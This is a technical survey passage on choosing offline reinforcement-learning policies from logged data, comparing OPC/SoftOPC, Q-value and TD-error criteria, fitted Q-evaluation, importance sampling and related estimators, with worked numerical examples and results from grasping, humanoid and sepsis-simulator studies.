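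$$(1-p)\,P(Q > b \mid \text{catastrophic}) = P(Q > b) - p\,P(Q > b \mid \text{feasible}).$$

The left side is the share of actions that are catastrophic but approved. Everything on the right can be estimated if $p$ is known and the successful attempts represent the feasible actions. The *off-policy classification* score, OPC, is the same quantity with its sign reversed, so that higher is better:

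$$\text{OPC} = p\,P(Q > b \mid \text{success}) - P(Q > b)$$

Irpan and colleagues set $p = 1$. They argue that the bound concerns a policy that has made no catastrophic choice so far, and an expert in that position would choose only feasible actions. They tried values from 0 to 1 in the tree, and 1 gave the best correlation. They also chose $b$ separately for each critic to maximise its score, so a critic whose values are all too high is not penalised.

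With these choices OPC can never be negative, because a threshold above every Q-value already gives zero. Substituting OPC into the bound would therefore imply an error rate of zero or less for every critic. So although the bound motivates the score, combining the two doesn't give a guaranteed success rate.

The second version, *SoftOPC*, drops the threshold and uses the Q-values themselves. With $p = 1$ it is

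$$\text{SoftOPC} = \mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{success}] - \mathbb{E}[Q],$$

with Q-values first averaged within each attempt so that long attempts don't dominate. If a fraction $q$ of the logged attempts succeeded, this equals $1-q$ times the gap between the average Q-value in successful attempts and the average in failed ones.

Here are five invented one-step attempts and the Q-values that three critics assign to them.

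| Logged attempt | Critic A | Critic B | Ten times B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Success | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Failure | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| *SoftOPC* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| *OPC* | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Critic A's values average 0.8 over the successes and 0.5 overall, so its SoftOPC is 0.3. Of the five attempts, only the two successes are above a threshold of 0.5, which gives an OPC of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Critic B gives one failure a higher value than a success, so any threshold low enough to include both successes also includes that failure, and its best OPC is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Multiplying B's values by ten leaves its greedy policy and OPC unchanged but raises its SoftOPC above A's.

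### How the new scores performed

| Task | OPC | SoftOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, one failure | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Tree, one success | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Pong | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Simulated grasping, familiar objects | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Simulated grasping, new objects | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Real grasping | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Unlike any of the baselines, both scores correlated with returns in the right direction in every task. They were less clearly better in simulated grasping. If the sum of advantages also correlated in the right direction there, it fitted the returns more closely than either score.

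On the real robots, the rough 95% interval around SoftOPC's 0.94 is 0.82 to 0.98, just above TD error's interval of −0.04 to 0.80. The appendix lists the score and success rate of all 15 models, which give a rank correlation of 0.98, slightly higher than the published figure. Six of the models appear below. "Image translation" refers to an extra network that converts images into one standard style.

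| Training | SoftOPC | Real grasp success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0.056 | 16.7% |
| Simulation with randomised images | 0.072 | 36.9% |
| Image translation | 0.113 | 65.7% |
| Randomised images and 5,000 real grasps | 0.152 | 84.4% |
| Image translation and 5,000 real grasps | 0.159 | 90.7% |
| Image translation and 3,000 real grasps | 0.166 | 88.3% |

The model with the highest SoftOPC performed 2.4 percentage points worse than the best of the 15. The model with the second-highest SoftOPC matched the best, so testing the top two would have been enough to find a model that good.

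All eight models trained on real grasps beat all seven of the others, so a metric could get a high correlation here just by scoring the first group above the second. SoftOPC also ranked the models well within each group. Its rank correlation, calculated from the listed numbers, is 0.93 among the eight and 0.86 among the seven. These groups are small, but someone choosing a model would want to know the order within each.

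The scores also suggest why TD error might have had the wrong sign. The seven models trained without real data had the seven lowest SoftOPC scores, so their critics gave similar values to successful and failed attempts. Critics that respond weakly to real images may give nearly the same value to every image, which would make their TD errors small at every step except the last. Irpan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

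### How far the result extends

Many robot tasks end in either success or failure, but this isn't true of many other tasks. Reviewers considered the restricted setting the main weakness of the paper by Irpan and colleagues. In the appendix, Irpan and colleagues outline an extension that splits a task with several possible returns into a series of success-or-failure tasks, one for each level of return, and adds up the scores. The sum would be an expected return if each score were a probability, but OPC scores are not probabilities.

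A reviewer also questioned the averaging over logged states, and asked what happens when the log is narrow or comes from a policy very different from the candidates. The published appendix has a partial answer. The real-world log came from two policies with success rates of 28% and 51%, and using only the weaker policy's attempts made SoftOPC's correlation slightly worse. In simulation, the researchers also tried a log from a script that acted at random 90% of the time and succeeded in only 1% of attempts. On new objects, SoftOPC's rank correlation was 0.94 and OPC's was 0.88, both higher than with the original log. A nearly random log covers many states, which probably matters more than its lack of successes. The experiment doesn't test the harder case of a narrow log from a policy very different from the candidates.

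SoftOPC's sensitivity to scale may be a greater problem for ordinary offline training. When Irpan and colleagues drew the first random tree critic's values from 0 to 1, the second's from 0 to 2, and so on up to 1,000, SoftOPC did worse and OPC did not change. When every critic used the range from 0 to 1,000, SoftOPC again did better than OPC. In the grasping experiments, the network's last layer forced every Q-value to lie between 0 and 1, which prevented runaway overestimation and kept the critics' scales similar. The Pong experiment had no such limit, and the discount varied between models. OPC fitted the Pong returns better, with an $R^2$ of 0.50 compared with 0.36 for SoftOPC. A search over discounts or pessimism penalties would be closer to the Pong experiment than to the grasping ones.

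The study did not include the average Q-value or the initial-state value among its baselines, so it did not test choosing the policy with the highest Q-value. SoftOPC subtracts the critic's average Q-value over the logged data, which removes any overestimate that is the same for every action. The initial-state value still includes that overestimate, but it ranked policies better than SoftOPC when Paine and colleagues compared the two a year later.

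## What did Paine and colleagues find when choosing hyperparameters offline?

Irpan and colleagues mostly compared checkpoints from a few training runs. A hyperparameter search produces more varied candidates, because it mixes network sizes, learning rates and algorithms. In 2020, Paine and colleagues trained 256 such candidate policies on each of ten simulated tasks. They ranked the policies using only the logged data, with the initial-state value as one of their metrics, and ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true return.

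### The tasks and the candidates

In four tasks, a simple simulated body has to do something like walk or swing a pole upright, and the state consists of its joint positions and velocities. In four more, a simulated robot arm handles objects, for example by placing a block in a box. The policy gets information about the objects only from two small camera images, and the reward depends only on whether the arm completes the task. In the last two, a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom has to move along a corridor or across gaps using a camera on its body.

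The logs ranged from 100 episodes for the pole to 16,000 for each humanoid task. The researchers took episodes from the entire training runs of other learning agents, including failures. Such logs cover far more states and actions than the records of one finished controller, which makes evaluation easier.

The search combined two network widths, two depths, two learning rates and eight training lengths, from 50,000 to 225,000 updates. This gave 64 policies each for behaviour cloning and D4PG, a relative of DDPG, and 128 for critic-regularised regression (CRR), which has an extra setting with two values. The 256 policies came from 32 configurations, each trained for eight different lengths. The search did not vary the discount factor or a pessimism penalty, the two settings most likely to make Q-values incomparable between runs. Rankings by Q-value could easily be worse in a search that varied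 them.

### How far each algorithm leaves the log

The three algorithms differ in what they adjust the policy to increase. Here $a$ is the logged action in state $s$.

| Algorithm | Quantity that policy training increases | Tie to the logged actions |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ | Strong |
| CRR | $w \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where the weight $w$ favours actions with high estimated value | Looser |
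| D4PG | $Q(s, \pi(s))$ | None |

Suppose the log contains two ways for a robot arm to approach a mug, one of which usually ends with the arm lifting it. Behavior cloning copies both in proportion to how often they occur, while CRR mostly copies the better one. D4PG may choose a third movement that isn't in the log if its critic gives that movement a higher value.

All three algorithms train their critics with the same update, whose target uses the current policy's next action. Cloning does not need a critic, so the researchers trained one alongside it that had no effect on the policy. Since the algorithms share the same data and critic update, differences in overestimation can be traced to the policy objective.

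### Overestimation by algorithm

The training critics overestimated returns on all ten tasks and for nearly every policy. They overestimated most for D4PG, less for CRR and least for behavior cloning. Overestimation was worst on the humanoid tasks, then the robot arm tasks, then the tasks with simpler bodies. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst.

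This order fits the idea that policies exploit errors in their critics, since D4PG has the most freedom to do so. That doesn't explain why critics also overestimate cloned policies, because nothing in the training of these policies favors overrated actions. Small copying mistakes may lead a cloned policy into states that the log hardly covers, where its critic's estimates are too high.

Paine and colleagues also noticed that better policies tended to be overestimated less, and concluded that reducing overestimation matters for learning good policies. Some of this pattern may come from arithmetic alone. If a critic gave every policy a value of 0.9, it would overestimate a policy with a return of 0.8 by 0.1 and one with a return of 0.2 by 0.7. The better policy would be overestimated less even though both received the same value.

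### Which statistic ranked policies best

The researchers calculated four statistics for each policy: the initial-state value, the average Q-value over all logged states, SoftOPC (the gap between Q-values in successful attempts and in all attempts), and the average TD error. They calculated each one twice, once with the critic from training and once with a new critic that FQE fitted to the finished policy.

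The refitted initial-state value ranked policies best. Its rank correlation with true return was above 0.9 on most tasks for cloned and CRR policies. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation was low for D4PG policies. It was also low there when policies from all three algorithms were ranked together, because the D4PG policies were overrated.

The initial-state value from the training critic came second. It ranked cloned and CRR policies better than D4PG policies, and it did better on the simple bodies than on the humanoid. The average Q-value was slightly worse. SoftOPC came next, even though the researchers had tried several definitions of a successful episode and kept the one that worked best. They suggest that Q-values along failed episodes may be unreliable, because the new policies would act very differently there. The refitted version of SoftOPC again beat the training version. TD error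 did poorly overall.

Regret@5, the return lost by testing only the five highest-ranked policies, followed a similar pattern. It was often close to zero for cloning and CRR, and often low for D4PG too. D4PG's regret was usually lower with refitted critics than with training critics.

Paine and colleagues compared these regrets with the regret of the median policy. This baseline is lenient, because the best of five policies chosen at random from 64 ranks about 11th on average. A regret close to zero is still a good result, but one slightly below the median's could come from a ranking no better than chance.

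The high correlations for cloned policies may also be easier to achieve than they look. All these policies imitate the same log, so much of the difference between them probably comes from how well each network learned to imitate it. A metric that separates undertrained networks from well-trained ones would already correlate strongly with return.

In *Offline Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the workshop version of the study, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) report that their best combination, the refitted initial-state value on CRR policies, did significantly better than SoftOPC from D4PG's training critics. They regard the latter as the closest match to the approach of Irpan and colleagues. The comparison changes the candidates as well as the metric, so part of the improvement comes from ranking policies that are easier to rank.

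*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that constrained algorithms such as CRR, refitting with FQE and the initial-state value are together "sufficient" for choosing hyperparameters offline. Paine and colleagues concluded this only for "the tasks we considered". The survey's summary also omits that the critics from training already ranked cloned and CRR policies fairly well. Learned Q-values were most misleading for policies that were free to leave the data, so the study doesn't show that they are useless for selection.

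### A different TD error

The study's result for TD error is weaker evidence than it appears. Irpan and colleagues used the mean *squared* TD error, but both versions of this study print a signed average over the log:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s')) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Positive and negative errors cancel in this average. Suppose half of one critic's TD errors are +0.5 and the other half are −0.5, while another critic's are all +0.1. The signed averages are 0 and 0.1, but the mean squares are 0.25 and 0.01, so the two statistics rank the critics in opposite orders. Unlike squaring, though, the signed average adds no penalty for random outcomes such as the slipping mug.

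But the signed average may say almost nothing about a trained critic. If a regression can shift all its predictions by the same amount, its squared loss is lowest when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - Q(s_i,a_i)\big) = 0.$$

Once training has settled, the signed average of the temporal-difference error on the training log should be close to zero whether the policy is good or bad, because otherwise a small shift in the critic's predictions would reduce the loss. Any average error that remains would mostly reflect how far the critic has moved since its targets were last updated. The critics in this study predicted a distribution of returns and used a different loss, but much the same argument applies.

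Paine and colleagues' more general explanation is that TD error describes the critic more than the policy. This agrees with the earlier theory. But if their code matched the printed formula, they did not test the squared TD error, which most people would use as a validation loss. The main evidence against the squared TD error comes from Irpan and colleagues, Fujimoto and colleagues, and van der Laan and colleagues.

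### Why refitting helps

FQE improves the ranking even though it uses the same log and the same critic update as training. FQE evaluates a fixed policy, whereas the critic's targets during training come from a series of different policies, so its values may still partly reflect earlier ones.

A new critic also helps for the same reason as the second critic in double Q-learning. A policy's high value may come from chance errors in the training critic, which a new critic is unlikely to repeat. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) also uses a separate critic to score policies that were built from a critic.

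Refitting also makes the candidates' value estimates more comparable. The training critics had different network sizes, learning rates and training lengths, all of which can affect the bias. FQE used the same network and 250,000 updates for every policy. Paine and colleagues did not measure how much each of these differences contributed to the improvement.

FQE cannot supply outcomes that the log lacks, however long it runs, so both critics may still overrate a movement that no arm tried. This fits the humanoid results, where refitting reduced D4PG's overestimation but a large amount remained.

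Refitting also takes a lot of compute. The study needed 256 FQE runs, or 64 million updates, per task. Training the policies took only 7.2 million updates if the eight training lengths were snapshots of single runs. Refitting only the policies that look promising would take less compute, but they may look promising because of the training critic.

### Later tests

Paine and colleagues tested one evaluation method, and only in simulation, where it is practical to measure the true returns of thousands of policies. They did not examine how much data reliable selection needs, or how the type of behaviour policy affects it. Later studies suggest that the data and the mix of candidate policies matter a great deal.

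| Study | Log | Candidates ranked together | Correlation of FQE's estimate with true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paine and colleagues | Whole training runs | One algorithm at a time | Above 0.9 on most tasks for cloning and CRR |
| Fu and colleagues | Whole training runs | Four algorithms | Median 0.69, from −0.23 to 0.94 |
| Qin and colleagues | A few similar policies with some noise | All the tested offline algorithms | Mean −0.005, from −0.28 to 0.34 |
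| Fakoor and colleagues | Mixed, from random to expert | Twenty settings of one algorithm | Mean 0.01 |

The last row uses Pearson's correlation and the others use rank correlation.

Fu and colleagues, including Paine, came closest to replicating the study. They used the same FQE implementation on nine tasks and pooled policies from cloning, CRR, D4PG and a fourth algorithm. The median rank correlation was 0.69, which is best compared with the original study's pooled results rather than with the 0.9 for cloning and CRR alone. The median regret@5 was 0.11, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst policies. On the hardest task, inserting a peg, the correlation was −0.23 and the regret was 0.73. Where this version of FQE did badly, it severely overestimated poor policies, as it had for D4PG on the humanoid.

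Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) found in *NeoRL* that FQE was of little use on data meant to resemble industrial records. There were nine logs of a simulated walking robot, one for each combination of three skill levels and three sizes (99, 999 or 9,999 episodes). Each log came from three policies of similar skill, with noise added to 20% of their actions. There were hundreds of candidate policies for each log.

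The rank correlation was negative for five of the nine logs. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, FQE's top choice scored 0.09 on average, while the average candidate scored 0.43. The top choice was worse than the average candidate for all nine logs. Even for the log with the highest rank correlation, 0.34, the top choice scored 0.009.

A few overrated policies could explain both the modest correlation and the terrible top choice. The candidates included policies trained inside a learned simulator with nothing to keep them close to the data. The best of these earned at most 1,047 on any of the nine logs, compared with 2,015 to 3,950 for the best CQL policies. Qin and colleagues do not break down FQE's errors by algorithm, so this explanation is untested. They also averaged Q-values over all logged states instead of starting states, but this choice made only a small difference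 in the 2020 study.

In *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues report results that are harder to reconcile with the claim that constrained policies are easy to rank. They trained 20 policies for each of 32 tasks, all with one algorithm that penalises both departures from the logged data and suspiciously high Q-values. FQE's estimates had an average correlation of only 0.01 with true returns, and the correlation was negative in 15 tasks.

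Some differences may explain this. When deployed, these policies sample 15 actions and take the one with the highest Q-value, so they can still choose actions that their critics overrate. Some logs are narrow, and a single runaway estimate can distort Pearson's correlation. The search also varied the strength of both penalties, so some candidates were much less constrained than others.

Fakoor and colleagues then added a penalty to FQE itself. For each logged state, the penalty takes the highest Q-value among several actions sampled from the policy and squares the amount by which it exceeds the logged action's Q-value. With the penalty, the average correlation rose to 0.37, and the correlation was negative on only four tasks. The improvement suggests that overestimation had caused much of the failure, although 0.37 is still far below 0.9.

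### Choosing settings for the evaluator

FQE also has hyperparameters. Paine and colleagues used the default settings of an existing CRR program for all tasks. They varied only the number of updates, which they tested on the four simple bodies. The rankings were fairly stable and generally did not get worse with longer training, but FQE eventually diverged for D4PG policies on the pole task. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) reports less stability on other data, with FQE diverging in several settings as training continued, including tasks with one-legged and two-legged robots.

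*Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) points out that using FQE to choose a policy's hyperparameters requires choosing FQE's own hyperparameters, and that there is no obvious reason to expect the second choice to be easier than the first.

The problem remained open in 2026. *DT²* (2026), a method for building simulators that help people choose between policies, uses FQE's initial-state values in place of the unknown true returns. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) still treats choosing its evaluator's main setting as a separate model-selection problem, and tests two validation rules for making that choice from the log. One tended to select small values on a set of robot tasks, and the other selected a broader range.

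## Does estimating each policy's return separately solve the problem?

An obvious response to unreliable training critics is to freeze each policy after training and estimate its return with a method built for evaluation. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this use of off-policy evaluation (OPE) as a standard framework for choosing policies. The highest estimate will still tend to be too high, but each estimate is now for a single fixed policy, and all of them use the same reward and discount.

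### Reweighting the logged episodes

Importance sampling changes how much each logged episode counts. With $\pi(a|s)$ and $\beta(a|s)$ again the probabilities that the candidate and the behaviour policy take an action, an episode of $T$ steps gets the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\beta(a_t|s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of weight times return over all logged episodes.

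Suppose the arm can make a clean or a clumsy movement at each step. The behaviour policy makes each half the time, and the candidate moves cleanly 80% of the time. Every clean step multiplies an episode's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and every clumsy step multiplies it by 0.4. The weights average 1, so the estimate is correct on average. But the average squared ratio at one step is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36, so the weight of a $T$-step episode has a variance of $1.36^T - 1$. The table compares this candidate with a milder one that moves cleanly 60% of the time.

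| Steps in the episode | Variance of the weight, 60% clean | Variance of the weight, 80% clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 468 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 4.75 million |

For the 80% candidate, a typical fifty-step episode with 25 clean and 25 clumsy movements has a weight of about 0.000014, so the estimate depends on rare episodes with very large weights. Reducing the standard error of the average weight to 0.1 would take about 475 million episodes for this candidate, compared with about 610 episodes for the 60% candidate.

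*Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This keeps the estimate within the range of the logged returns and usually makes it more accurate, but adds some bias. If one episode holds nearly all the weight, the estimate depends almost entirely on that episode's return. Tang and Wiens let policies that pick a single action in each state deviate from it 1% of the time, so that one mismatched action doesn't reduce an episode's weight to zero. In their task, which has eight actions and a log of random choices, an episode with one mismatch then has 1/693 of the weight of an equally long episode with none.

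### Correcting a critic with the log

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a critic's value for the starting state and uses the weighted log only to correct it. Write $w_t$ for the product of ratios up to step $t$, and $\hat{V}(s)$ for the critic's average value over the candidate's actions. One episode then contributes

$$\hat{V}(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t w_t \big[r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

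The bracket is a TD error with its sign reversed. For example, suppose a clean movement in a one-step task earns 0.9 and a clumsy one 0.3, while the critic assigns them 0.7 and 0.3. For the 80% candidate, the critic's estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Half the logged movements are clean, and each adds a correction of 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The clumsy ones add nothing, so the average correction is 0.16, which brings the estimate to the true value of 0.78.

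The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the critic or the probability ratios are right. A good critic also reduces the variance, because the weights multiply only the critic's errors instead of whole returns. However, the weights still explode over long episodes. The behaviour policy's probabilities are also often unknown. Researchers then have to estimate them, so both the critic and the ratios can be wrong.

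### Visit frequencies and learned models

Those weights explode because they concern whole sequences of actions. *Marginalised* importance sampling compares only how often the candidate and the log visit each state and action:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)}\, r\right]$$

Here $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted share of the candidate's steps with state $s$ and action $a$, and $d^{\beta}(s,a)$ is the share of the log with that state and action. If the choice of movement does not affect what comes next, the ratio for the 80% candidate is 1.6 for a clean movement and 0.4 for a clumsy one, however long the episode. If a clean movement earns 1 and a clumsy one 0, the estimated reward per step is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which equals the candidate's actual reward per step.

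This ratio is unknown in real tasks, so an estimator has to learn it from a consistency equation much like the Bellman equation. The estimate then depends on how well the chosen functions can represent the ratio. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) found one such method highly competitive on long tasks with few states. The method could fall behind others when the input was images, because it needs a measure of how similar two states are, and a good one is hard to choose.

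Another approach is to build a simulator from the log and run every candidate in it. One model learns to predict the next state, and another learns to predict the reward. Small errors compound over a long run. Suppose a candidate has to carry a mug for fifty steps, and the true probability that its grip holds is 0.99 at each step. If the learned model estimates that probability as 0.97, it predicts a success rate of 22% instead of 61%. The model must also extrapolate when a candidate makes movements that aren't in the log.

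### What FQE removes and what it keeps

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's return without multiplying importance ratios or simulating episodes. Unlike fitted Q-iteration, which trains a policy, it keeps the candidate policy fixed and computes the target from the action that policy chooses, instead of the maximum over actions. Using that action's value adds no upward bias on average, as long as the policy's choice is unrelated to the critic's noise.

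Estimating a policy's return by bootstrapping still requires values for actions that the log may not contain, and this combination can make the estimates diverge. Suppose the log holds only one kind of transition, with no reward, and the network generalises so that the candidate policy's next action always gets twice the value of the logged action. With a discount of 0.9, each round's target is then 1.8 times the previous value. A value that starts at 0.01 reaches 3.57 after ten rounds, although the true value is zero and the calculation never takes a maximum over actions.

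Liu and colleagues found that, in practice, FQE often diverged on policies trained with conservative Q-learning, and another research group told them it had seen the same problem. Tang and Wiens clipped every target to the range of possible returns, from −1 to 1. Clipping stops values from growing without bound but still allows overestimates within that range.

### How the estimators compare

Voloshin and colleagues ran 33 estimators on eight tasks, from small graphs to an Atari racing game. They measured error in the estimated return, not how well the estimators ranked policies, and counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one. FQE did so in 23.7% of conditions, the best form of importance sampling in 4.7%, and a hybrid of FQE with importance weights in 30.0%. No estimator was consistently best, and learned models did badly when the state was an image. On the racing game,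 which had 1,000-step episodes, FQE and the other regression-based methods did not convincingly beat the plain average of the logged returns.

Tang and Wiens directly tested policy ranking in a simulator of patients with sepsis. Each patient has a diabetes indicator and four vital signs, and each step offers eight combinations of three treatments. The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, and logged episodes last at most 20 steps. They trained 96 policies with fitted Q-iteration, varying the network size, the learning rate and the number of training rounds. They then ranked the policies using 10,000 validation episodes of random treatment, and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

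| Metric | Rank correlation with true return | Extra models to fit for 96 policies |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | 1,920 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | 1 |
| Learned model | 0.66 | 2 |
| Doubly robust, with FQE as critic | 0.64 | 1,921 |
| Initial-state value from training | Below 0.3 in size | 0 |
| Root-mean-square TD error | Below 0.3 in size | 0 |

Selecting policies by Q-values or temporal-difference errors left high regret even when the researchers tried the top five or ten policies. Every off-policy evaluation (OPE) method in the table had almost no regret once they tried its top five. The doubly robust estimator ranked policies worse than either of its components did, and its first choice sometimes had a return more than 0.5 below the best policy's. The learned model estimated returns close to zero for nearly every policy but preserved some of their order.

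FQE is accurate but takes a lot of computation. Running 20 rounds for each of 96 policies requires 1,920 regressions, and the rounds for each policy must run in sequence. Importance sampling needs only one model of the behaviour policy, however many candidates there are. Tang and Wiens therefore used it to shortlist 24 policies and ran FQE only on those. This took a quarter of the regressions, and the final choice was at least as good as with FQE alone. The shortlist became less dependable only with very little validation data, such as 500 episodes.

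The benchmark by Fu and colleagues separates favourable logs from unfavourable ones. The favourable half is the set of nine tasks described earlier, where offline algorithms trained the candidates on the same logs that the estimators use. In the other half, the logs come from sources such as human demonstrations, maze planners and random policies. Most candidates there are snapshots from separate online training, so they may behave quite unlike anything in the log. Each task has 10 to 96 candidates. The researchers ran eight estimators from the families above and report a rank correlation of 0.69 in the favourable half and 0.25 in the other.

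FQE and learned models clearly beat importance sampling and visit-ratio methods on the favourable logs. On the unfavourable logs, a version of FQE had the lowest error and the lowest regret@1, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimates ranked the policies better. In the task where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, only importance sampling had a correlation consistently above zero. It was also among the best methods for a running humanoid, even on the favourable logs. Where the learned model failed, it gave all policies similar values, much as it did for the sepsis patients, whereas FQE overrated bad policies.

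FQE has since helped to choose policies for physical robots. In *120 Minutes and a Laptop*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained robots to drive or walk to the place shown in a photograph. In simulation, FQE's estimates for successive checkpoints had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the success rate. For the real robots, they trained for 50,000 steps, ran FQE every 1,000 steps and deployed the checkpoint with the highest estimate. With two hours of data and the larger of two image encoders, a four-legged robot reached its goal in all 40 attempts in an empty room and in 85% of attempts in each of two cluttered rooms.

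The team reports real-world results only for the chosen checkpoints, so these rates cannot show whether FQE did better than keeping the last checkpoint. Conditions were also favourable, because the robot had gathered its data through deliberately varied random movement and the candidates were all checkpoints of one algorithm.

### Choosing the evaluator's own settings

In their 2025 paper on choosing evaluators, Liu and colleagues describe tuning FQE's own settings, such as network size and learning rate, as a chicken-and-egg problem.

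Held-out data can help with some estimators. A model of the behaviour policy predicts logged actions and a learned simulator predicts logged next states, so ordinary validation applies to both. But the simulator that predicts best may not evaluate policies best. Its error is usually measured as the distance between predicted and actual next states. Liu and colleagues point out that this distance depends on how the state's coordinates are scaled and is biased when outcomes are random.

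FQE has no equivalent label. Each of its rounds is a regression, and Tang and Wiens ended each one when its held-out loss stopped improving. This guards against overfitting that round's targets, but the targets may be wrong. They ran FQE for 20 rounds, the length of the longest episode in their log. In a test on choosing when to stop training, 20 rounds gave lower regret than fewer or more. They suggest that approximation errors may make the estimates less accurate when FQE runs longer.

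Researchers sometimes get around the problem by using information that an offline user would lack. For example, Fu and colleagues tuned one visit-ratio method against true returns on a pole swing-up task, then used the same settings for every other task.

New evaluators add settings that also have to be chosen. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* mixes the usual one-step target with one that bootstraps after two steps. At a discount of 0.9, an error in the Bellman equation can produce a value error up to 10 times as large with the one-step target alone, and up to about 5.3 times as large with the two-step target alone. But the two-step target requires products of two probability ratios, which raises the variance. The best mixture depends on the task and the log. In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues were still working on how to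 choose between evaluators, using tournaments that the next section explains.

### A proposal with error guarantees

*Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* treats each combination of FQE settings as a rule $X$ that turns one critic into the next. Given a critic $f$, the rule runs a regression on the targets $r + \gamma f(s', \pi(s'))$ and returns a new critic. Let $L(X; f)$ be the new critic's mean squared distance from those targets on held-out data. One of the paper's four methods compares this loss with the lowest that any of the candidate settings achieves on the same targets:

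$$\text{Regret}(X; f) = L(X; f) - \min_{A} L(A; f)$$

Since all settings share the same targets, the targets' random spread adds the same amount to each setting's loss and cancels when the losses are compared. Suppose the spread adds 0.04, and two settings have true squared errors of 0.01 and 0.03. Their losses are 0.05 and 0.07, and subtracting the lower loss gives regrets of 0 and 0.02. The better setting is therefore selected, which plain TD error would not guarantee.

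The method runs every setting for all the rounds of FQE, adds up the square roots of each setting's regrets, giving later rounds more weight, and keeps the setting with the lowest total. This takes a lot of computation because each setting must also be tried on the critics that every other setting produced. With ten settings and twenty rounds, that means 2,000 regressions for a single policy.

In return, it limits the error in the estimated return. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

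$$C D\left(\varepsilon + \frac{C}{n^{1/4}}\right),$$

where $C$ is the discounted number of steps, $D$ measures how far the candidate policy's visits depart from the log, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best available setting, and $n$ is the number of held-out transitions.

The guarantee assumes that the log covers every state and action the policy can reach, which nobody can check from the log, and that the held-out data was not used to fit the candidate critics. It also only compares the chosen setting with the best one on the list, which may itself be inaccurate. In the example, the better setting would still have had zero regret if its squared error had been 5 instead of 0.01, as long as the other setting's error was larger.

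Even in a perfect setting with a million transitions, $D = 1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on the error is large. At a discount of 0.9, it is about 3 on a scale of returns from 0 to 10. At 0.99, it is about 316 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it provides no guarantee. Halving the data term takes sixteen times as many transitions. Actual errors may be far smaller than the limit, but the limit is much too loose to confirm small differences between candidate policies.

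### When the ranking is dependable

Every estimator depends on the data's coverage. In 2025 experiments on a simulated one-legged robot, Liu and colleagues mixed data from the policy being evaluated with data from a very different one. As the evaluated policy's share of the data fell, most methods for choosing an evaluator did worse. Tang and Wiens saw a milder effect. Regret generally rose slightly when they replaced data from random treatment with narrower data from a near-optimal policy that acted at random 10% of the time.

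Longer episodes make the estimates less accurate, but a larger gap between the policies can reduce accuracy more. Voloshin and colleagues measured the total mismatch as the largest probability ratio raised to the power of the episode length, so a ratio of 1.6 over ten steps and a ratio of 2.56 over five both give about 110. Starting from short episodes and similar policies, they increased this measure by the same amount in two ways. Lengthening the episodes increased the error about tenfold, while widening the gap between the policies increased it about a hundredfold.

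A log can cover the actions a candidate policy would take even if the behaviour policy is not close to the candidate. For example, a log of random treatments covers what a skilled policy would do, but hardly any of its episodes resemble the ones that policy would produce. FQE can still work with such a log because it combines single transitions from different episodes, while importance sampling needs whole episodes that match. Fu and colleagues report that, in their experience, all methods work better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the candidate.

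The grasping arm meets these conditions fairly well, because each attempt takes at most twenty steps and the log comes from several controllers. Hospital records are harder, because clinicians don't choose treatments at random. If a new policy prescribes a treatment that clinicians never gave to patients in that state, the records contain no outcomes that any of these estimators could use to work out the policy's return.

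## Can Bellman errors be turned into a usable selection criterion?

Most of the tests that discredited Bellman errors used squared TD error, which mixes the Bellman error with the variance of random outcomes. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* argued in 2023 that researchers had therefore abandoned them too early. It suggested that Bellman errors had failed because researchers estimated them badly, the logged data had too little variety, or every candidate critic had an error too high to be informative. Several methods now estimate the error better, but that addresses only the first of these problems.

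### Averaging the targets by regression

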